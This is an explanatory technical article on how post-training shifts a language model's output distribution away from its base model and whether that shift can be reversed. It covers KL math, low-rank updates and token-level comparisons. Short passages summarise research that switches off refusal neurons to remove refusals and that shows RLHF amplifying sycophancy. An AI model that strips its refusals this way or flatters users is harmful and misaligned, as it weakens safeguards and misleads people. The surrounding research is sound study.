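# How post-training shifts a language model's output distribution away from its base model, and whether the shift can be reversed

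## Base models, post-training and what it means to reverse a shift

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. In pretraining, developers train it on trillions of words of web pages, books and code to produce a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Post-training also has less intended effects on the length, layout and wording of replies, how much they vary, and how readily the model agrees with the user. How large these changes are and whether anyone can undo them depend a good deal on the measure used and on what counts as a return to the base model.

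### From next-token prediction to an assistant

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each position in a training document, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. To generate text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A model's *output distribution* is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible continuations of a given context, and each reply is one draw from it.

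This objective does not specifically reward answering a question. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with more quiz questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain? What is the capital of Italy?", while an assistant replies "The capital of France is Paris." The base model may still have learned the fact. Raschka points out that if the prompt ends with "Answer:", a base model may well continue with "Paris", because questions are often followed by answers in text.

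*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the fact that 2009 started on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

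Developers get from the one to the other with some mixture of four methods.

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective of pretraining and changes the data. The model now trains on example prompts paired with the replies a developer wants. InstructGPT, OpenAI's model of 2022, used roughly 13,000 such examples according to Barolo, and later systems often use millions.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People look at several replies to one prompt and mark which they prefer, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices as a score, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Lambert stresses that SFT works token by token towards one given reply, whereas RLHF grades whole replies and also pushes the model away from bad ones.
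- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same kind of data, pairs of preferred and rejected replies, but adjusts the language model directly and needs no separate reward model.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. For the mathematics problems in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not.

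A developer may use several of these in sequence or go straight from the base model to RLVR. Post-training uses very little text compared with pretraining. *OLMoTrace* (2025) counts the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute, at 4,575 billion tokens for pretraining, 34 billion for a further stage called midtraining, and 1.6 billion for all of post-training, or about one token in 2,900. Even so, Lambert notes that a few thousand SFT examples can change a model substantially.

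The training replies are formatted with a *chat template*, a fixed set of special tokens and role labels that mark where each user and assistant turn begins and ends. Raschka warns that a post-trained model can do much worse under a template it did not train with, and that a base model has no guaranteed interpretation of the role markers. This makes the two models difficult to compare, because using the template gives the base model tokens it may never have seen, while omitting it puts the post-trained model outside the setting its developers trained it for.

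### Entropy, KL divergence and the choice of contexts

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a distribution. For next-token probabilities p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, it is

H(p) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Low entropy means nearly all the probability lies on a few options. The *branching factor* is the exponential of the average entropy per token, and can be read as the number of plausible next tokens.

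KL divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

It is zero when the two agree everywhere, and it becomes very large when p favours tokens that q all but rules out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two tokens can follow the question about France: "Paris", and "The" as the start of a full sentence. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5. The post-trained model gives "The" 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1. The base model's entropy is then ln 2, or 0.693 nats, with a branching factor of 2; the post-trained model's entropy is 0.325 nats, with a branching factor of 1.38. The divergence of the post-trained model from the base model is

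0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats

The divergence in the other direction is 0.511 nats, so researchers have to state which direction they measured. Entropy alone can also miss a shift entirely. A third model that gives "Paris" probability 0.9 and "The" 0.1 has the same entropy as the post-trained model, but the divergence between them is 1.76 nats.

All these figures belong to a single context. A distance between two models is an average over many contexts, so it depends on the choice of contexts. For complete replies, the direction of the divergence determines which contexts are used. D(post‖base) is the sum of the per-token divergences along each reply, averaged over replies that the post-trained model wrote, while D(base‖post) averages over replies that the base model wrote. *Features as Rewards* (2026) computes both, each on completions from the model it averages over. The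 KL term that developers use during reinforcement learning is a different measure, because its reference need not be the base model. Guo and colleagues, for example, periodically replaced their reference with the latest version of the model they were training.

The measured size of the shift depends heavily on context. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at every token and found a median of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text without a chat template. That comparison changes the text and the template at once, but they also gave the base and post-trained 70B models identical replies formatted as an assistant's turn, a user's turn and plain text. The format changed the post-trained model's entropy considerably and the base model's only modestly. A researcher who averages over web pages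 and one who averages over assistant replies can therefore correctly report very different numbers for the same pair of models.

### Low-rank updates

Some attempts at reversal train the post-trained model further, and a cheap way to do that is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry of such a matrix W. LoRA freezes W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

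W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. With r = 16, LoRA instead trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of that total.

This economy limits the product BA to changing W along at most r independent directions. If post-training added a matrix Δ to the base weights, a LoRA update can cancel Δ exactly only if Δ has rank r or less. Even when exact cancellation is impossible, the update may still bring the model's outputs close to the base model's. An attempt to recover a base model from gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights but no public base version, used a LoRA update.

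### Three claims that go by the name of reversal

*Weight recovery* means getting back the base model's parameters. To test it, one subtracts the recovered matrices from the originals and checks that the differences are zero, or at least far smaller than the changes post-training made. This is stricter than most purposes require, since different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering a layer's hidden units and the next layer's inputs to match can move every weight without changing the outputs.

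*Distribution recovery* means getting back the base model's probabilities. Here the test is the KL divergence between the recovered model and the original base model on text not used in the recovery. The natural comparison is the divergence between the post-trained model and the base model on the same text. The test should cover several kinds of context, because a recovered model could match its base closely on news articles and still answer like an assistant when given a chat template.

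*Behavioural recovery* means only that the text looks like a base model's. People can test this by reading samples or by measuring length, variety or the rate of refusals. Because these tests do not strictly require the original base model, behavioural recovery is the easiest claim to make about a model whose base version nobody outside the company has seen. It is also by far the weakest claim, because the right prompt may get rambling, web-like text out of a post-trained model without any change to its weights, and samples that look alike to a reader can come from distributions that assign very different probabilities to less common tokens.

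Recovering the base model's exact weights would also recover its output distribution, and recovering that exact distribution would recover its behaviour. But a model can behave like the base model without having the same distribution, and it can have the same distribution without having the same weights.

### An uncertain reference point

All this assumes a base model trained on general text that includes no assistant text. Recent base models do not fit that description well, partly because some assistant text gets into their training data by accident. Guo and colleagues report that the training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model beneath DeepSeek-R1, consisted only of plain web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The last model that *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes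 as free of synthetic text from earlier models is davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model.

Developers also add such text on purpose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists every source in the 100 billion tokens used for midtraining, a stage that comes before the developers call the model a base model. About 6% of the tokens are instruction data, including examples from an SFT dataset that the institute had built for its earlier Tülu 3 models, and about 8% are step-by-step reasoning traces, many of them generated by other post-trained models. The midtraining pool of the earlier OLMo 2 also included instruction data, 17.0 billion tokens of it according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). When Ettinger and colleagues trained models on an intermediate version of the Olmo 3 mix with and without the instruction data and traces, the model trained with them scored higher on every group of base-model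 benchmarks, averaging 50.7 against 48.8.

Olmo 3's developers left the chat template out of the base model's training data. In a trial that included the template's special tokens, the model produced those tokens during testing. The scoring code could then no longer parse its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore been trained on plenty of instructions with replies, but not on the special tokens that surround them in later training.

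Base models even refuse some requests. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful queries to three base models and found refusal rates of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B. They then searched each model for a small set of neurons, under 1% of the candidates, that could produce refusals on its own. Switching those neurons off reduced the refusal rate on a second set of harmful queries to between 0 and 0.63%. Because the search optimised for this effect, the result is stronger evidence that refusal can be separated from the rest of the model than evidence of where the refusals came from. They may come from assistant transcripts that leaked into the pretraining data, but people also decline requests in ordinary writing, and base models from before the release of ChatGPT refuse some harmful prompts too. A refusal from a supposedly restored base model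 therefore doesn't prove that the restoration failed, and its refusal rate has to be compared with that of the original base model.

The base model is often unavailable for comparison. The companies behind the leading proprietary assistants do not publish their base models, and some open releases lack them too. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap among the larger sizes of the latest Qwen generations. Its own comparisons, like those in many other studies, use the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Olmo 3 is the most convenient of these because its developers released every intermediate checkpoint, so a researcher who distrusts the official base model can use the checkpoint from before midtraining. For the biggest commercial assistants,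 outsiders can test behavioural recovery at most. They have to infer the size of the shift from these open families, and the inference depends on how closely the companies' post-training resembles that of the open models.

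## What the training objectives predict

Some of the shift follows from the training objective alone. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and for DPO, a short formula gives the output distribution that training would reach if it ran to completion. Anyone who knew the reward could invert the formula to recover the starting distribution. However, real training breaks the formula's assumptions in several ways, and the formula does not apply to SFT.

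### The optimum of reward with a KL penalty

In RLHF, developers want replies that score well, but they also want the model to stay near a fixed *reference model*, partly because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from. For one prompt, let p_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a complete reply y, and let r(y) be that reply's reward. Training looks for the distribution p that maximizes

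Σ p(y) r(y) − β D(p‖p_ref)

The coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution by defining a new distribution:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln[p*(y)/p_ref(y)] + β ln Z, and putting this in place of r(y) turns the objective into

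β ln Z − β D(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a prompt has three possible replies and β = 0.5.

| Reply | Length in tokens | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| B | 200 | 0.3 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.27 |
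| C | 300 | 0.1 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.66 |

The new distribution is 1.06 nats from the reference. Its mean reward is 1.587, and subtracting the penalty of 0.530 gives a score of 1.057. The unchanged reference model would score 0.5 on the same objective, and a model that always gave reply C would score 0.849.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence that updates it. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply (here, reply C), even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximizing expected reward, and the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure.

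The exponential form also depends on the direction of the penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that penalizing D(p_ref‖p) instead gives a different optimum. In the example, that optimum would be 0.145, 0.140 and 0.715.

DPO keeps the usual direction of the KL penalty and has the same optimum as RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues put the rearranged formula for r(y) into a standard model of how people choose between two replies. That model uses only the difference between the two rewards, so Z cancels, and the loss depends only on the probabilities that the trained model and the reference give to each reply.

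### The reference is usually the SFT model

In Rafailov and colleagues' account of RLHF, the reference is the SFT model. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), likewise uses a per-token penalty for departing from the SFT model. The penalty therefore doesn't limit how far SFT moves the model from its base. Inverting the formula perfectly would recover the SFT model, which is already an assistant. The formula describes the whole shift only when a developer runs reinforcement learning directly on the base model and keeps that model as the reference.

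Developers also chain stages together. Ettinger and colleagues ran Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on the DPO model, which they had built on the SFT model, because it consistently did better than starting from the SFT model. If each stage reached its optimum with the previous model as its reference, the exponents would add up:

p(y) ∝ p_SFT(y) exp(r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂)

The same sum applies when developers periodically replace the reference model during one run, as DeepSeek-R1's developers did. Under the same assumption, k rounds with the same reward and β are equivalent to one round with β/k, so a penalty that looks strict in each round can still allow a large total shift.

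### Why unrequested traits grow

Mean length in the example rises from 150 tokens to about 259, although nobody put length into the reward. To see how this happens in general, write t for 1/β, so that a larger t means stronger optimization, and let p_t be the optimum at that strength. Differentiating its logarithm gives

d ln p_t(y)/dt = r(y) − E_t[r]

where E_t is the mean under p_t. A reply gains probability when its reward is above the current average. For any feature f of a reply, such as its length, multiplying by f(y) p_t(y) and summing over replies gives

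dE_t[f]/dt = E_t[f r] − E_t[f] E_t[r] = Cov_t(f, r)

As t increases, the mean of a feature changes at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with the reward. In the example, the covariance of length and reward is 45 at t = 0, rises to about 62 at t = 1, and falls to about 39 at t = 2 (β = 0.5). Mean length grows by the same amount whether labelers liked long replies or longer replies happened to be more accurate.

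*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a closed-form expression for the total change and applies it to agreement with a user's false belief. The change in the mean of f is the covariance of f with exp(r/β) under the reference model, divided by Z (the paper's β is the inverse of the one used here). For length in the example, this is 899.8/8.28, or about 109 tokens.

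Because the exponential weights the highest rewards so heavily, a trait can become more common even if its average reward is low. Suppose half of all replies have some trait, and 99% of those score 0 while 1% score 4. Every reply without the trait scores 1. Weak optimization (a large β) makes the trait rarer, since its average reward is only 0.04. But at β = 0.5, the few replies that score 4 get enough weight to raise the trait's share from 50% to 81%. A reward model that looks unbiased on average may therefore still amplify a trait.

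### Running the formula backwards

Solving for the reference model gives

p_ref(y) ∝ p*(y) exp(−r(y)/β)

With the correct rewards and β = 0.5, the calculation recovers the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 exactly. Using β = 0.6 by mistake gives 0.49, 0.35 and 0.16. This result is still close to the reference, at 0.029 nats, whereas training had moved the model 1.06 nats. But the error in the odds between two replies grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. Here the odds are off by a factor of exp(gap/3), which is 1.95 for A and C and about 22,000 for two replies whose rewards differ by 30.

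An outsider usually knows neither the reward nor β. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged, so only the differences in reward between those replies matter. But the post-trained model alone does not reveal those differences, because calculating them as β ln[p*(y)/p_ref(y)] requires p_ref, the reference model the outsider is trying to recover. Any two models that give every reply a nonzero probability fit the formula for some reward, so the formula predicts nothing unless the reward is known from another source.

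There may be no single value of β to find. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, describes either fixing β or varying it during training to reach a chosen divergence.

Training also tends to stop well short of the optimum. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used β = 0.05 for most of its reinforcement learning. At that value, the formula multiplies a reply's odds by e²⁰, about 485 million, for one extra unit of reward. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches some threshold. If training stopped early, inverting the formula with the nominal β overcorrects. For instance, if training in the example stopped at the distribution for β = 1 (0.28, 0.38 and 0.34), inverting with β = 0.5 would give estimated base probabilities of 0.83, 0.15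 and 0.02.

Very small probabilities make the shift hard to reverse, even with a perfect reward model. At β = 0.1, the probability of reply A falls from 0.6 to about one in 81 million. Anyone with the weights can still compute the model's probability for A, but training barely constrains whether it is one in 81 million or one in a billion, and inversion greatly magnifies the error. A hard filter is worse because it sets the probability of rejected replies to zero, which no multiplication can undo.

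OpenAI added a term to InstructGPT's final objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, in order to recover performance lost on public benchmarks. With this term, the optimum is no longer the SFT model's distribution multiplied by exp(r/β).

SFT is the most serious obstacle to reversing the shift, because it fits new data instead of reweighting what the model already produces. If the demonstrations for a prompt contain responses A, B and C in the proportions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, a model that fits them perfectly ends with those probabilities whatever it started with. Two base models with opposite preferences would become indistinguishable on that prompt. Real SFT stops before a perfect fit and covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so much of the base model's distribution may survive, but the objective does not determine how much.

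### Forward and reverse KL

SFT and reinforcement learning both minimize a KL divergence, but in opposite directions. SFT minimizes the *forward* divergence, D(data‖p), which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to a reply that appears in the data. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimizes the *reverse* divergence, D(p‖p*), as the rewritten objective above shows. This divergence is large when the model produces replies that have almost no probability under the target, and smaller when the model leaves out some of the replies that are likely under the target.

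*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) used bell curves to represent old knowledge and a new task, and found that whether forward KL, the SFT objective, forgets less than reverse KL depends on how many curves the model has. With a single curve, forward KL forgot slightly less, as one might expect from an objective that pushes a model to cover everything. By the time the model had learned the new task to a set level, its overlap with the old curve had dropped by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. With two curves, forward KL moved probability out of the old one and lost 0.12 of the overlap, while reverse KL left the old curve largely intact. A language model with many kinds of behaviour probably resembles the second case more. But reverse KL also began to forget when the new task was far enough from the model's starting point.

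SFT and reinforcement learning differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the divergence. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar mixture and shows that SFT on new data alone drives the old component's weight to zero. If a fraction of the data comes from the old component, SFT keeps that component's weight at exactly that fraction. The reinforcement learning target in this analysis includes the old behaviour from the start. Much of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come from using the starting model to build the target, and SFT can gain some of that advantage by mixing in old data.

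### Whether reinforcement learning stays closer to its start

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting distribution even without a KL penalty. They prove that, under idealized conditions, training on a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct distribution with the smallest D(p‖p_start). If replies B and C are correct and A is wrong, this training drops A and keeps B and C in their old ratio, at 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a divergence of 0.92 nats. SFT on demonstrations that always use C also leads to only correct replies, but with a divergence of 2.30 nats.

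Their experiments trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty improved the new task and left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, whereas SFT gained on the new task at the expense of the old ones. Forgetting tracked D(start‖trained), measured on prompts from the new task. In a toy network that classified images, a quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. The divergence explained 71% in the language models. (Lambert quotes the 96% figure without mentioning that it comes from the toy network.)

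The toy network also made it possible to construct the correct labels closest to the starting model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is good evidence that the distribution a model learns affects forgetting more than the algorithm does.

Chen and colleagues found the same gap in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning, but a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tests by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no average loss on the other tests. Across the smaller models for which they report divergences, the correlation between forgetting and divergence was 0.52. The table shows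 one group of runs, in which the SFT run with the larger divergence had less forgetting than the other SFT run.

| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained on MMLU | D(start‖trained) | Average loss on other tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the starting model's own correct replies | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| SFT on a larger model's correct replies | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |

The first row does not fit the idealized argument. Keeping only the starting model's correct replies should give the closest correct distribution, yet SFT on those replies moved the model almost ten times as far as GRPO did, probably because the model fits a small, fixed set of samples too closely. When Chen and colleagues generated fresh replies at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting. The benefit seems to come from training on what the model currently writes, which reinforcement learning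 does at every step.

Other tests of KL as a predictor of forgetting have had mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six runs per combination of model and task. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as divergence grew, though less so in larger models.

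Researchers also disagree about how much the explicit penalty helps. Removing it made little difference in Chen and colleagues' experiments, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. *APO* (2025) reports that, in models that handle images as well as text, removing the penalty speeds up learning on reasoning tasks but lowers scores on general benchmarks.

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on a sequence of recent tasks and found severe forgetting under both SFT and reinforcement learning. The usual penalty did not prevent it and slowed learning on new tasks. They point out that the penalty applies only to prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on how the model's outputs change on prompts from earlier tasks.

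Most of these experiments also start from post-trained models, so they measure distance from an assistant rather than from a base model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, is an exception. It compares Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with versions trained by RLVR. On the trained models' own answers to competition mathematics problems, one method, which used no KL penalty, left the next-token distribution almost unchanged at more than 83% of token positions, and another did so at more than 98%. SFT from the same base model changed far more positions. Most assistants go through SFT before reinforcement learning, so much of their distance from the base model may already be there when reinforcement learning begins.

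## Comparing base and post-trained models token by token

One way to see what post-training changed is to run both models on the same text and compare their predictions at each position. At most positions, the base model would have chosen the same token as the post-trained model. This agreement alone doesn't establish that post-training changed only the model's style, because a few changed tokens can redirect a whole answer and the usual measure misses some large shifts.

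### Base rank

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares a post-trained model with its base model at each token of an answer. The post-trained model answers a prompt by greedy decoding, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, the base model reads the same prompt and the answer so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next token. The *base rank* of the post-trained model's chosen token is its position when all possible tokens are ordered from most to least probable under the base model. Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or more.

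Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of tokens had a base rank of 1 and 92.2% were in the base model's top three, which implies an overall shifted share of 7.8%. Lin and colleagues reported a slightly lower share, 5% to 7%, for three pairs of 7B models: Llama 2 and its chat version, Llama 2 and Vicuna (an SFT model built on it), and Mistral and Mistral-Instruct. Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In one sample answer, the word "Chihuahua" and the facts about the dog's size were all unshifted. The KL divergence between the models fell over the course of an answer, and the average base rank dropped below 5 soon after the first five tokens.

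In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to newer models that they had trained on reasoning problems, some with SFT and some with GRPO.

| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, base against post-trained | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, before and after SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, before and after GRPO | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

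The SFT figures are similar to those from 2023, but they measure how much further training changed models that were already post-trained, since Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen3 models and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The comparison between SFT and GRPO is also uneven. They evaluated the SFT models after about 1,500 steps and the GRPO models after 190, and used a learning rate five times as high for SFT. Some of the gap must come from the amount of training, though the gap is consistent with other evidence that reinforcement learning changes fewer tokens than SFT.

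### What the ranks leave out

Base rank ignores changes in probability that leave the order of tokens the same. Suppose the base model gives "The" 0.51 and "Paris" 0.49, and the post-trained model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The base rank of "The" is 1, so the position counts as unshifted, yet the divergence is 0.62 nats. A model can therefore lose most of its variety with hardly any change in base rank, and detecting the loss requires a measure such as the branching factor. Base rank can also change when the probabilities barely do. If the base model gives its top two tokens 0.41 and 0.40 and the post-trained model swaps those figures, the new top token has a base rank of 2, although the divergence is only about 0.0002 nats.

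*Sparse but Critical* avoids this problem by comparing whole distributions. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two models from the average of their distributions. This measure is symmetric and ranges from 0 to ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Over 83% of positions are almost unchanged under DAPO and over 98% under SimpleRL, the two RLVR recipes mentioned earlier. DAPO leaves more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens, while SimpleRL restricts the updates more tightly.

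The Qwen Pilot Team then looked only at positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1. At about 30% of them, the trained model's most probable token was also the base model's most probable token. It was in the base model's top three at over 80% of them for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Classifying positions by base rank would therefore have labelled most of these substantial changes as unshifted or marginal.

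The agreement figures also measure the base model on text that the post-trained model generated. By the tenth token, the base model is conditioned on nine tokens of an assistant's answer, and it learned in pretraining to continue text in the same style. Lin and colleagues point out that a base model can fluently complete an answer once it has the words "Thank you for asking! The". This conditioning probably explains some of the fall in divergence along the answer. If the base model agreed with the post-trained model at 77.7% of positions independently, its own greedy decoding would match the post-trained model's for 20 tokens less than 1% of the time. In practice it would usually diverge even sooner, because the shifted positions cluster near the start.

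A small share of shifted tokens can also add up to a large distance between the models over a whole reply. If the post-trained model is nearly certain of a token and the base model gives it a 5% probability, that token contributes about 3 nats. If a 200-token answer has 14 such tokens (7%) and the models agree perfectly on the rest, the total is about 42 nats, and the base model is about 10¹⁸ times less likely than the post-trained model to write that answer.

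### Swapping a few tokens between models

*Sparse but Critical* tests whether the few changed positions matter. One model writes an answer to a competition mathematics problem, and whenever the divergence between the two models passes a threshold, the other model supplies the next token. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, an American competition for school students. Swap counts are averages per answer and exclude cases where both models picked the same token.

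| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Swaps | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On the 2025 competition, swapping in an average of 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was decisive. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader, and some meant nearly the same as the tokens they replaced, but they still made the solution go wrong.

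These results support the idea that the base model can already carry out most steps of a good solution. But the trained model still runs at every position, and its disagreement with the base model determines where tokens are swapped. Choosing those positions may require most of what SimpleRL learned, so the results don't show that the 38 tokens contain everything it learned.

The pattern also depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compares GRPO with RLRT, a variant of RLVR meant to encourage exploration. GRPO kept about 80% of the base model's leading candidates and mostly reordered them. With RLRT, the overlap fell to about 50% among the top 20 tokens, and many more positions changed substantially. Tokens with a base probability below one in a thousand became the top choice more than ten times as often under RLRT as under the other methods. A count of changed tokens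 from one training method is therefore a poor guide to how another method changes a model.

### Disagreement where the base model is unsure

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, found that the base model's uncertainty predicts much of the disagreement. They compared Llama-2-70B with its chat version on GSM8K. Where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.1, the two models disagreed over 90% of the time. That probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions where the models disagreed.

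This pattern arises partly because a slight change in the odds is enough to put a different token first when probability is spread over many tokens, whereas displacing a token with probability 0.99 takes a large change. The pattern therefore does not show that post-training acts only on uncertain predictions. In *Sparse but Critical*, SimpleRL mostly changed the base model's uncertain predictions, but DAPO also changed many confident ones.

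Fei and colleagues used the pattern to develop a text-generation method they call nudging. A large base model generates text until the probability of its most likely token drops below a threshold. A small post-trained model then supplies one word, such as "Sure," or "So,", and the base model continues. About 10% of the output tokens come from the small model. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

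| Family | Large base model | Small post-trained model | The two with nudging | Large post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, the two Gemma models scored 6.7% and 4.7% separately and 86.0% together, compared with 82.0% for the large post-trained model. The small model can hardly have supplied that ability, so the large base model must already have had it but needed help to use it. Fei and colleagues chose the best-performing threshold for each model family, which somewhat inflates the nudged scores. The small post-trained model is also an imperfect substitute for the large post-trained one. At shifted positions in answers to open-ended prompts, the large Llama 2 chat model's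 most likely token was among the small chat model's top three about 70% of the time. For OLMo on GSM8K, the figure was only 38%.

### Following instructions with little or no training

If most of the shift is style, a good prompt might replace post-training. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt containing a description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples. They wrote the example answers in ChatGPT's style, with an engaging opening, a detailed list where appropriate and a closing summary. In one example, the user asks about torturing a friend, and the answer offers sympathy and safer suggestions.

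GPT-4 scored the replies to 800 ordinary prompts on five qualities, from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the replies to 200 harmful prompts for safety. With URIAL, the base Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the base Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its chat version. Llama-2-7B rose from 2.90 with a plain template to 4.33 with URIAL, while its chat version averaged 4.47. Its biggest gain was in safety, from 1.57 to 4.29. These are good results for a prompt, but the judges came from the same family of models whose style the examples imitate. Lin and colleagues say that models may still need training for coding, mathematics and agent tasks.

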